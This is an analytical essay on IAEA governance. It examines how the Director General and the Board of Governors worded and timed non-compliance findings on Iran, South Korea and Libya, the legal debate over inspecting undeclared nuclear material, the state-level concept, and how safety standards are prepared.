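In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The following June, Mohamed ElBaradei reported that Iran had failed to meet its obligations to declare nuclear material and facilities. In November 2003 he reported that Iran had been developing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for 18 years without telling the agency, and had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. He called these "breaches of its obligation to comply" with the safeguards agreement. He did not use the term "non-compliance", although the two phrases seem to mean the same thing.

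He also wrote that there was "no evidence" so far that the undeclared work was related to a weapons programme. He added that, because of Iran's "pattern of concealment", the agency would need time before it could conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful. The Carnegie Endowment's *IAEA Report Inconclusive on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2003) quoted the "no evidence" statement and added, "Not yet, anyway." John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said the statement was impossible to believe.

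ElBaradei and Bolton disagreed about what counted as "evidence". ElBaradei apparently meant that his inspectors had found nothing that tied the secret work to a bomb, while Bolton considered 18 years of hiding an enrichment programme to be evidence in itself. Both are normal uses of the word, but readers were likely to take ElBaradei's sentence as a statement about Iran rather than about what the agency had found. Twelve years later his successor, Amano, reported that Iran had made a "coordinated effort" on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. According to the IAEA, he added that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. ElBaradei may have described his evidence accurately in 2003 but still misled governments about Iran's work.

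In November 2003 the Board deplored Iran's breaches but did not find Iran in non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran a month earlier to suspend enrichment, and did not want to lose that agreement by referring the case to the UN Security Council. The United States wanted a referral. ElBaradei sided with the Europeans and, as Hibbs noted, discouraged the governors from finding Iran in non-compliance.

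The suspension broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China were among those abstaining. The finding rested on the failures and breaches that ElBaradei had described in November 2003. The Board had waited 22 months to classify them as non-compliance, and in that time Iran's conduct towards the negotiators had changed.

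The Board then postponed the report to the Security Council, saying it would settle the timing and content later. After Iran restarted enrichment research at Natanz in January 2006, the Board voted on 4 February, 27 to three with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December.

The delay had some benefits. Inspectors had wider access while the Board waited, because Iran voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006 (IAEA, 2025). They lost that access once the Board had reported Iran. But the governors had also made a legal finding depend on the progress of negotiations, which gave Iran good grounds to call the finding political, even though nearly all the facts behind it were beyond dispute.

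### South Korea and Libya, 2004

In August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under an Additional Protocol that had just come into force, South Korea told the agency about experiments that it should have declared years before. In 2000, scientists at a government institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent, not far below the 90 percent typical of weapons. In the early 1980s, other scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium.

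ElBaradei reported to the Board in November, at the same meeting that discussed Iran. He called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of "serious concern", but wrote that the quantities were not significant and that he had no indication that the work had continued. The Board did not vote. In summing up the discussion, its chair shared the concern and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. Neither ElBaradei nor the Board made a finding of non-compliance or notified the Security Council.

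Much of this was reasonable, because Iran had hidden an industrial-scale programme and repeatedly changed its story, whereas South Korea had disclosed laboratory work by a few scientists. But the small amount of material and South Korea's honesty afterwards are reasons for a mild response. They do not show that it complied, because it had enriched uranium without declaring it.

The Board had handled another confession differently in March 2004. Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme three months earlier and invited inspectors in. The Board found Libya in non-compliance under Article XII.C, praised its cooperation, and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". It could have treated South Korea the same way with little harm to the country. The cases differed in that Libya had tried to build a bomb, while South Korea's government denied any such aim. But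 South Korea was also an American ally with a large nuclear industry, and critics of the agency have suspected a double standard ever since.

### The comprehensive assessment of 2025

The Board closed its first long investigation of Iran in December 2015. A second began in 2019, when inspectors started to find man-made uranium particles at places that Iran had not declared. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and that it had tried to clean up the sites. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board adopted five resolutions that called on Iran to cooperate.

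In the last of these, the Board requested a "comprehensive and updated assessment" by spring 2025 at the latest. That assessment, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), quotes the request in its opening paragraphs. Among other things, the Board asked whether the agency could verify "the non-diversion of nuclear material", which is the question in Article 19. The Board had thus set the report's deadline and asked for the conclusion that a later resolution would need.

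Grossi delivered the assessment, GOV/2025/25, on 31 May. He concluded that three undeclared locations, and possibly others, had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material, and the agency could not tell whether that material was still outside safeguards. He also reported "no credible indications" that such a programme was continuing. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* singled out this finding as critical.

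When Grossi presented the report to the Board on 9 June, he did not use the word "non-compliance", but he did make one legal judgment. Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the agency about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and Grossi called this "contrary to its legal obligations". If he could make that judgment about a reporting rule, his office also allowed him to make it about undeclared uranium, and he chose not to.

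The Director General's report did not use the word "non-compliance", but others did. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, by Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) of an American research institute, described it as a report on Iran's "non-compliance" six days before the Board voted. Iran argued in its formal reply, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, that the absence of any evidence of diversion reaffirmed that its programme was peaceful. That claims too much, because the agency cannot confirm the peaceful use of material it cannot trace.

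On 12 June the Board adopted its own text, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C, and that the agency could not verify non-diversion under Article 19. Grossi had written that he could not provide assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, and the Board cited this as the reason the case raised questions for the Security Council. The Board repeated many of his concerns in the preamble but left out the "no credible indications" passage.

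Nineteen governors voted for the resolution, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 governors abstained and two did not vote, the German broadcaster DW reported. The 19 were a large majority of the 22 votes cast for or against, but just over half of the Board. As in 2005, the Board put off reporting the matter to the Security Council.

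### The attack and Iran's accusation

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined in by bombing nuclear sites. Iran has since accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to both countries, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, an online newsletter article. Grossi called the claim that IAEA data had helped the attackers "an absurd narrative" and said the agency had never shared confidential inspection information, according to Iran International's *Iran’s law on restricting IAEA work cannot bind agency, Grossi says* (2025). Inspection data are secret, so outsiders have no good way to check either statement.

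Iran makes another accusation that does not depend on a leak. Within days of the attack, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, replied that the statement came too late. He said Grossi had obscured the lack of proof in a biased report, Western governments had used the report to obtain the resolution, and Israel had used the resolution as a pretext for war.

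Much of the evidence suggests that Grossi did not prepare the ground for an attack. The Board had ordered the assessment six months earlier and set the deadline, and Israel must have planned a campaign of that size long before 31 May. The sentence that Iran needed was in the report, where any government could read it. But Grossi left it out of his speech on 9 June, though he mentioned the uranium stockpile and his inability to give assurance. If he had given it equal prominence, he would have been much harder to accuse, but Israel would very probably have attacked anyway.

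### Fifteen months without a report

Iran's parliament passed a law on 25 June 2025 restricting the agency's work, and inspectors could then visit only the Bushehr power plant. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By November, inspectors had returned to almost all the facilities that were not attacked, but to none of those that were, according to Grossi's speech that month (IAEA, 2025).

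The Board adopted another resolution on 20 November by 19 votes to three, with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. In the text, which the IAEA published the same day, the Board requested quarterly reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, with copies to the Security Council. The Security Council's old resolutions on Iran, which had lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal, had come back into force in September. Iran responded to the Board's resolution by formally cancelling the Cairo agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). As in 2006, a stronger resolution led to inspectors losing access. The governors who voted for it could answer that the Cairo agreement had not got anyone into the bombed sites.

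The agency stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict, and a new war with the United States and Israel broke out at the end of that month. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had carried out one routine inspection, at Bushehr, in early June (IAEA, 2026).

Two days after that speech, the governors adopted a resolution titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to three, with 10 abstentions. One member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to WTOP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). The Board recalled the finding of non-compliance and repeated the finding under Article 19. The emphasis had moved from traces of old activities to the enriched uranium that Iran had declared before the attacks and that nobody had checked since. Grossi had also strengthened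 his wording. He now called the lack of access a matter "of compliance" with the safeguards agreement, though he still did not say that Iran was violating it. The Board again did not report Iran to the Security Council.

In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that it could not keep delaying its report to the Security Council. Their statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), called the report a "mandatory obligation" and listed the meetings since June 2025 at which the Board had postponed it or passed up the chance to make it. They said that Grossi and his team had done their job and that "it's time that the Board do the same". The EU, in a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, described the referral as a "procedural step" that the Statute required.

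This argument was awkward for the four governments because they had drafted the June 2025 resolution that postponed the report. If the duty is strict, they had helped the Board neglect it for more than a year. The better defence of the delay is that Article XII.C sets no deadline and the Board wanted to give diplomacy a chance. But on that reading the Board can postpone a mandatory report indefinitely, as long as it never refuses to make one.

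The resolution passed on 9 September by 23 votes to three, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. Baghaei said that there was no basis for a referral because Iran had not been in non-compliance, and that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). His second argument is reasonable for the period after June 2025, since inspectors can hardly work in a country under bombardment. It does not apply to the original finding, which concerned unexplained uranium traces and came before the war, as Al-Monitor (2026) noted.

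The vote was the Board's first referral of Iran to the Security Council in 20 years. But Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can block further measures, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Security Council already received Grossi's reports, so the referral gave it the Board's judgment but little new information. The Council met on 27 October, when Grossi urged Iran to grant access immediately, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported.

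Iran did not do so. In November Grossi told the Board that the agency still had no information about, or access to, any declared facility except Bushehr. According to Haberler's *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*, for about 18 months it had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, meaning an unbroken record of where the material is. The last estimate, from just before the attacks, was 440.9 kilograms. JNS's *Iran* reported that at the end of the month Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the agency could not demand access until it condemned the strikes.

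In September 2025 Grossi refused to denounce individual states, saying that political condemnations would undercut his role. In June 2026 he told the Board that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable", without naming an attacker. He treats the United States and Israel much as he treats Iran, describing the conduct and leaving governments to judge it.

### Who should use the word

The dates and outcomes show how differently the Board has treated cases that reached it through the same procedure.

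| Case | Director General's report | Board finds non-compliance | Board reports to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | March 1993 | April 1993 | With the finding |
| Iran | November 2003 | September 2005 | February 2006 |
| Libya | February 2004 | March 2004 | With the finding, for information only |
| South Korea | November 2004 | Never | Never |
| Syria | May 2011 | June 2011 | With the finding |
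| Iran | May 2025 | June 2025 | September 2026 |

Grossi's practice rests on the view that a Director General should state technical facts and let the governors judge them. Article XII.C supports this view, since the Board acts on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". The governors also represent the countries that will have to impose sanctions or live with a war, and an official they employ should not commit them in advance. The finding involves questions that inspectors have no special skill in answering, such as whether a state acted in good faith and whether it has done enough to correct a breach. The Director General also has a practical reason to leave the judgment to the Board, since he has to send his inspectors back to the country afterwards.

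Critics of this view reply that no wording is neutral. If the inspectors believe that a state has broken its agreement and the Director General writes "failures", he gives the governors a reason to treat the matter as minor. ElBaradei's "no evidence" gave governments that opposed a referral something to quote. Grossi's refusal to vouch for Iran was just as useful to governments that wanted one, and lawyers still argue about whether he applied the right standard. Article XII.C gives the critics some support, because it makes the inspectors responsible for determining compliance and requires them to report "any non-compliance". The drafters seem to have expected the word to appear in the report, before any vote.

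The critics are right about the wording, but they overrate its effect. In 2003 ElBaradei gave the Board a full account of the breaches and used a term that meant almost the same as non-compliance, yet the governors waited 22 months to make a finding because the Europeans wanted to negotiate. In 2025 Grossi left "non-compliance" out of his speech, and the Board made its finding three days later. Wording probably matters most in cases such as South Korea's, where no powerful government was pressing for a finding and the Director General's mild description gave everyone a way to end the matter without one.

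### Reporting in standard terms

Under one proposal, the Secretariat would automatically report every serious breach within a fixed time, in terms the Board had agreed in advance. The Board might, for example, define categories such as undeclared nuclear material, an undeclared facility and a refusal of access, with a set sentence for each. The Director General could add an explanation, but could not replace "non-compliance" with a milder term or delay the report until a better moment.

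In its annual Safeguards Implementation Report, the Secretariat states its conclusions for each type of safeguards agreement in largely standard language. In the report for 2025, Director General Grossi wrote that the agency was unable to draw a conclusion about the nuclear material Iran had previously declared. Governments seldom accuse the Director General of slanting these conclusions, because he uses much the same wording for every state.

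Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the Department of Safeguards until 2005, has proposed making part of the Security Council's response automatic too. Under a standing resolution, inspectors would gain wider rights of access in any state that the IAEA found in non-compliance. Because the Council would agree on the consequences before anyone knew which country would face them, its permanent members would find it harder to protect a friendly state.

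If reporting were automatic, a government that expected a referral might not disclose its own breaches, as South Korea disclosed its experiments. The Libyan case largely answers this objection, since the Board can find non-compliance, thank the state for confessing and report it for information only. A harder problem is that inspectors would still need to use judgement even with set phrases. The investigation of Iran depended on whether somebody judged its explanations "technically credible". The Director General would exercise discretion in deciding whether a breach belonged in one of the categories, rather than in wording the report. He would still have less discretion than before, because he would have to defend that decision by comparison with earlier ones.

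Automatic reporting would also protect Grossi. Iran could hardly accuse him of timing a report to suit Israel if the rules had fixed both its date and its wording. A government that wanted a softer report would have no reason to press him for one.

It would not reduce delay on the Board, which accounts for the longest gaps in the table. To reduce that delay, the governors would have to bind themselves, for instance with a rule requiring a vote on referral at the first meeting after a finding. They could probably adopt such a rule without amending the Statute, since the Board makes its own rules of procedure. The governments that called the report mandatory in September 2026 did not propose such a rule.

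## Who interprets the inspectors' mandate

The Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 concerned, among other things, uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. Some international lawyers argue that inspectors may not investigate undeclared material as they did there, because Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. If these lawyers are right, the Secretariat has been exceeding its mandate since the 1990s, with the Board's support. The Secretariat, the Board and the inspected state can each read an unclear clause differently, and the agreement gives none of them a general power to settle its meaning.

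### Correctness and completeness

A state's declaration is correct if it accurately describes the nuclear material it lists, and complete if it leaves none out. Inspectors check correctness by counting and measuring the listed material, and completeness by searching for material that isn't in any record.

Both duties are supposed to follow from Article 2 of the comprehensive agreements. It gives the agency the right and obligation to ensure safeguards apply "on all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state. The word "all" suggests completeness, but the same sentence restricts safeguards to "the terms of this Agreement". Most of those terms describe how to check the state's own accounts.

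For about 20 years, until the discoveries in Iraq, inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. Laura Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) lists the decisions that followed. In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference asked Hans Blix to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's nuclear inventory. The Board's 1992 decision on special inspections reaffirmed that all nuclear material in peaceful activities must be under safeguards. In 1993 the Board called for inspectors to check whether North Korea's declaration was complete.

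In February 1995 Blix asked the governors to confirm the point for every comprehensive agreement, as part of the Programme 93+2 reforms. The papers and the Board's debates are in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995). The Secretariat wrote that inspectors had neglected completeness for practical reasons, not legal ones. It described a broad reading of the agreements, under which the agency has whatever powers it needs to do its duty, and a narrow reading, under which it has only the powers that the text spells out. The Secretariat took a middle course, claiming the powers it found stated or clearly implied in the text and proposing to ask states for the rest. It added that, for the agency, "the ultimate authority" on interpretation "rests with the Board".

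Brazil's governor, Machado Quintella, objected that this was a new purpose and required new legal instruments. She had studied the records of the committee that drafted the model agreement in 1970 and found nothing to support the Secretariat's account of what the drafters wanted. She said the earlier decisions concerned two particular countries, and Brazil had expressed reservations both times. Cuba's governor said the Board could not confirm Blix's text within the existing legal framework. Mexico's governor wanted an additional instrument for any measure that went beyond the agreements.

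Blix compared the old inspections to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to see there. But he conceded that the Board had limited authority to interpret a safeguards agreement, because the agreement was a bilateral instrument and so "not open to interpretation exclusively by a policy-making organ of the Agency".

The chair then drafted a compromise in which the Board reiterated that the agreements' purpose was to verify that nuclear material did not go to weapons. "To this end", the safeguards system "should be designed" to verify correctness and completeness. Blix had asked the governors to make completeness part of the purpose, but the chair's text made it a means to that purpose. The text also said that the Board was not yet deciding on any specific measure or its legal basis. Cuba still wanted the sentence on completeness removed, and the Philippines insisted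 on an addition of its own until the United States proposed a vote. After a 40-minute break, the Board accepted the chair's summing-up without a vote.

For the June meeting, the Secretariat sorted its measures into two groups. The first contained measures it thought the existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could already enter. The second contained measures that needed new consent, such as visits to research sites without nuclear material, and became the basis of the Additional Protocol. Blix told the governors that his staff disagreed about how far the existing authority went. The Board took note of his plan to carry out the first group "at an early date" and urged states to cooperate.

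### The case against the Secretariat

Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, attacked this reading in *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards* (2012), a long post on the blog Arms Control Law. He objected to a sentence in Director General Yukiya Amano's reports on Iran, in which Amano confirmed that Iran had not diverted its declared material but wrote that he could not give credible assurance that it had no undeclared material. A footnote in the reports cited the Board's 1995 debate as proof that the Board had confirmed the agency's duty to check for both diversion and undeclared material.

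Joyner's first point was that a safeguards agreement is a treaty between one state and the agency, and that one party to a treaty cannot decide alone what it means, whether through the Director General or the Board. Article 22 of Iran's agreement sends disputes over interpretation to arbitration. In a later post, *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), he added that the Board represented only 35 of the agency's 162 member states at the time.

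He then argued from the text that, since safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms" of the agreement, the agency has no authority beyond the procedures in it. These are mainly reports from the state and routine inspections at agreed points. He also asked why states had negotiated an Additional Protocol if the agency already had the right to search for undeclared activities. He concluded that Iran was in full compliance with its agreement because all its declared material was accounted for.

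In *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), on the same blog, Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont considered whether the 1995 decision could have settled the meaning of the agreements. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of any later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning. Dupont found no such agreement in 1995, because several governments had opposed Blix's wording and he saw no sign that they had changed their minds.

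### Rockwood's reply

Rockwood, who retired in November 2013, had been responsible for the legal side of safeguards at the IAEA. She argues from the text that "all" nuclear material means all of it, whether or not the state has reported it. She also cites the negotiations of 1970 and 1971, in which the committee rejected one government's proposal that inspection should deal "solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned".

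Her third argument rests on the Board's decisions from 1991 to 1993, before anyone had drafted an Additional Protocol. Critics said these decisions concerned individual countries, or that a chair's summing-up was not a formal decision. She answers that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board has often decided through a chair's summing-up, even on Iraq's and Romania's non-compliance.

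She argues that the duty to check completeness comes from the comprehensive agreement. That agreement provides few tools for doing so, mainly special inspections, and the Additional Protocol adds more. She rejects the view that the agency may follow up signs of undeclared work but may not look for them, because it is unlikely to find signs it does not look for.

### Which steps hold

Joyner is right that the Board cannot settle the meaning of a bilateral treaty by itself. Blix told the governors much the same in 1995. Joyner's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* also cites the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment against Japanese whaling. The Court refused to treat International Whaling Commission resolutions that Japan had not supported as agreement on the whaling treaty's meaning. But it held that resolutions adopted by consensus may be relevant to interpretation, so Joyner goes too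 far when he calls the Board's decisions irrelevant.

In 2012 he also misread the 1995 record, writing that the Board had never endorsed the chair's text. The record of the following meeting shows that it did. He acknowledged the decision in 2013, after the Secretariat had added that record to its footnote. He then argued that the Board had accepted the text only as a majority view, and that the text referred to powers the Additional Protocol would later provide. The second argument has some force, because the governors expressly left the legal basis of the measures open. The Secretariat therefore claimed more in its footnote than the decision supports.

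Joyner's claim that the mandate covers only declared material is much weaker. He accepts that special inspections can reach places the state has not declared. Article 19, which applies when the agency cannot rule out diversion, covers material "required to be safeguarded", which plainly includes material that a state should have declared but did not. Article 22, on which he relies, also excludes the Board's findings under Article 19 from arbitration, and the inspected state agreed to that exclusion in its own treaty. The Board therefore has something close to a power of interpretation on this question, though it has no general one.

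The historical evidence is mixed. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's chief lawyer before he became Director General, wrote in 2011 that for decades the agency "was expected only" to verify what states declared. Joyner quotes this to show that Rockwood's view is a later invention. However, an agency can leave a power unused without anyone having agreed that it lacks that power, and the rejected proposal suggests that the negotiators considered Joyner's limit and refused it. Quintella read the same negotiations differently, but a specific rejected text is better evidence than a general impression of the records.

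Rockwood's distinction between duty and tools also explains why states had good reason to negotiate the protocol even if the right already existed. Inspectors could use that right only through special inspections, so it was a poor substitute for routine access. The Secretariat's practice fits this view, since it concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if both agreements are in force. Otherwise it vouches only for the declared material.

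Rockwood's argument has a limit that governments sometimes overlook. If the comprehensive agreement gives the agency a duty but few means of carrying it out, a state without a protocol does not break the agreement merely by refusing the wider access that only a protocol provides. Joyner warns that Rockwood's reading would let inspectors go anywhere as often as they liked, but she does not claim that. The two disagree about access less than their language suggests. They disagree more about what the Director General may say when he has not been given enough access to reach a conclusion.

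Much of the search for undeclared activities does not require access. Analysts in Vienna can study satellite images, trade data and scientific papers without the state's permission or help.

### The route to a court

No arbitrators had ruled on completeness when Joyner wrote in 2012. He had to imagine how a panel would approach the question.

Under Article XVII of the IAEA Statute, members must refer a dispute about the Statute to the International Court of Justice if they cannot settle it by negotiation or agree on another method. But only states can be parties to a case there, so Iran could not sue the agency, and a safeguards agreement is a separate treaty from the Statute. A more useful provision of Article XVII lets the Board or the General Conference, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation, ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question within the scope of the agency's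 activities.

Such an opinion would not be binding, but it would carry far more weight than a footnote. Governments that support the Secretariat have little reason to request one, because the agency already follows their interpretation of the mandate, and a narrower interpretation from the Court would weaken theirs. Their opponents would need a majority in the Board or the Conference to request an opinion, and with that majority they could stop the practice without the Court.

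### Inspecting the state as a whole

The argument over completeness returned in 2012, when Russia challenged what the Secretariat calls the state-level concept, in which inspection planning starts from the country rather than the individual facility. Under the older method, the Secretariat's criteria set the number and type of checks at each facility according to the kind of plant and the amount of nuclear material, on the assumption that any state might have everything else it needed for a bomb.

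Amano explained the method in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). In every state with a comprehensive agreement, the agency aims to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, undeclared production at declared facilities, and diversion of declared material. Analysts then identify every technically plausible path by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, without judging whether it wants one. They rank the paths, decide what inspectors would need to detect on each, and choose measures to detect it.

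In a country whose only nuclear facility is a reactor, for example, one path is to divert spent fuel and extract its plutonium at a hidden plant. The Secretariat would look for signs of this extraction, perhaps by taking samples at research institutes or studying what the country's scientists publish. It also considers six "State-specific factors", which include the country's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting system and how well it has cooperated with the agency.

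The method can reduce inspections as well as redirect them. Rockwood gives the example of a country where the agency is satisfied that there is no hidden plant for extracting plutonium. Inspectors could then visit an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times.

The Secretariat had introduced this method gradually, beginning with individual plans for some countries in 2001. In 2002 the Board took note of the integrated safeguards framework, which combined the tools of the two agreements in countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared activities. In its safeguards report for 2004, the Secretariat first used the name "State-level concept" and announced that it would extend the method to all states with comprehensive agreements, and for years nobody seriously objected.

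### Russia's challenge

At the 2012 General Conference, Russia and other states complained that the concept would lead the Secretariat to make political judgments about countries. They wanted definitions of terms such as "safeguards-relevant information", and they questioned whether the Secretariat could apply the concept without approval from the Board or the Conference. Some suggested that it was deciding matters "behind closed doors". Rockwood, who was still at the agency then, found Russia's motives unclear. Russia, a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement and had supported the earlier reforms.

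The legal part of the complaint was weak because, under the model agreement, the agency must already consider how effective a state's accounting system is when it decides how often to inspect. The agreement therefore never required identical treatment. The worry about political judgment had more substance. Inspectors can count late declarations, but they may also judge "cooperation" on impressions, and some of the agency's information comes from governments that are hostile to the state concerned.

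The Conference asked Amano to report to the Board, and he submitted an 11-page report in August 2013. He wrote that the Secretariat assessed the six factors objectively and did not use them to grade states. The governors had many questions, so when they took note of the report in September, they also noted his promise to write a fuller one.

The Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014. In August Amano issued the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which was about five times as long. He gave several assurances:

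- The concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not change the interpretation of existing ones.
- Accounting for nuclear material would remain at the core of safeguards.
- The Secretariat would consult each state when it developed a plan for it, particularly about inspections on the ground.
- It would keep the Board informed.

The Director General did not ask the Board to decide whether to adopt the state-level concept. The Secretariat would keep using its plans for 53 states and would prepare others. As in 2013, he recommended only that the Board "take note", which it did in September 2014. The General Conference has since repeated his assurances in its safeguards resolutions, including that the concept does not replace the Additional Protocol.

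The Secretariat had updated all 53 plans by 2016, according to NTI, and has since prepared plans for other states. In its guidance for national authorities, the IAEA now presents the concept as part of its normal work. Russia obtained explanations and written limits but did not stop the practice.

### What "taking note" does

According to Rockwood, when the Board "takes note" of information, it acknowledges receiving it without approving or disapproving. In practice, the effect has been much closer to approval.

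| Year | The Secretariat's proposal | The Board's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Measures that it thought existing agreements allowed | Took note of the plan and urged states to cooperate | The Secretariat began to make them routine |
| 1997 | A model Additional Protocol | Approved it | Each state decides whether to accept a protocol |
| 2002 | Integrated safeguards | Took note | The Secretariat introduced them country by country |
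| 2013–14 | The state-level concept | Took note twice | The Secretariat updated its plans and extended the method |

The Secretariat proposes a method and explains why the existing agreements allow it. The Board takes note, and the Secretariat starts work. A few years later, the Secretariat cites the Board's response as part of the legal background to its next proposal. Amano's 2013 report opened with a background of this kind, going back to 1991. The agency's website even described the 2002 decision as the Board's "approval" of integrated safeguards.

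The most important choice comes before the Board meets, when the Secretariat decides whether its existing authority covers a measure. If it decides that it does, it can go ahead unless the Board objects. Otherwise it needs the Board's approval and then each state's consent, which can take decades. In 1995 the Secretariat decided that much of what it wanted needed this approval and consent. But its lawyers make the first judgment, and a government that disagrees has to persuade a majority of the Board to overrule them.

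The Board could reverse this by requiring a vote before the Secretariat applies any new method in the field. Governors would then have to take responsibility for the method, and the inspected states would have a clearer decision to challenge. But governors would be voting on technical plans that few of them have the staff to assess, and a state under suspicion could lobby against the method before inspectors had used it. A narrower rule would require the Secretariat to publish its legal reasoning whenever it claims that an existing agreement covers a new practice, as Blix did in 1995, and would let any governor demand a vote on that reasoning. The Secretariat would still make the first judgment, but governments could no longer leave it unclear whether they had accepted it.

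## Safety standards and emergencies

Under the IAEA's written rules on nuclear safety, the Board approves the agency's principles and requirements, and the Director General issues the detailed guides on his own authority. Governments can accept this because the standards seldom bind them. In an emergency the Director General cannot give orders, so his influence depends on which governments let his experts in. By contrast, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency even if most of his expert advisers disagree.

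### Who writes the standards

The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers (Delattre, 2024, *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards*). The Safety Fundamentals contain one objective, protecting people and the environment from radiation, and ten principles. The Safety Requirements set out the conditions that operators and regulators must meet to achieve that objective. The Safety Guides recommend ways to meet the requirements. The agency had published 134 standards by 2024, most of them guides.

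An agency official starts the process by writing a proposal explaining why the agency needs the standard. Expert committees review the proposal. The five committees cover nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste safety, transport safety, and emergency preparedness. The Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior national regulators, then decides whether the work should go ahead. Agency staff and outside experts write the draft, and governments have 120 days to comment on it. The committees check how the staff have dealt with the comments before the Commission endorses the text.

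The next step depends on the standard's tier. According to the IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), the Fundamentals and Requirements go to the Board, which can approve a text, comment on it or decline to approve it. Guides go straight to publication. For a text that needs the Board's approval, the manual's minimum times plus the 120 days for comments add up to about two years.

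The Director General can influence a text before it reaches the governors. Governments nominate candidates for the Commission, but he appoints its members and chair for four years, according to the IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards*. The Commission endorses the upper tiers of the standards for the Board and decides whether guides are suitable for publication "under the authority of the Director General". His staff also edit every draft, and their duties include rewriting or deleting "statements likely to have adverse political, financial or other consequences for the IAEA".

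The Board used to have a larger formal role. Under the IAEA's *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), the agency issued its safety standards, including recommendations, "under the authority of the Board of Governors". The present process dates from 1995, when the Secretariat informed the Board of a uniform procedure for preparing and reviewing standards. The governors kept the vote on principles and left most of the technical detail to regulators and staff, which is sensible because few governors have the expertise to improve a technical guide.

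It depends on governments having time to read the drafts. Rostechnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, has reported support in the committee system for replacing two stages of review with one and halving the comment period to 60 days. These changes would get standards to users sooner, but a small regulator that now struggles to answer in 120 days would have less chance to object before the Director General issued a guide.

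### When a standard binds a state

Article III.A.6 of the Statute authorises the agency to establish safety standards. The agency must follow them in its own operations, and a state must follow them in projects that use material, equipment or other help from the agency, such as a research reactor obtained through an agency project. Otherwise, they apply only where the parties to an agreement, or a single state, ask the agency to apply them.

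Otherwise, states can choose whether to follow the standards, although many national regulators copy them into their own rules. Some standards become binding in other ways. For example, the international dangerous goods codes for shipping and aviation include the agency's rules for transporting radioactive material.

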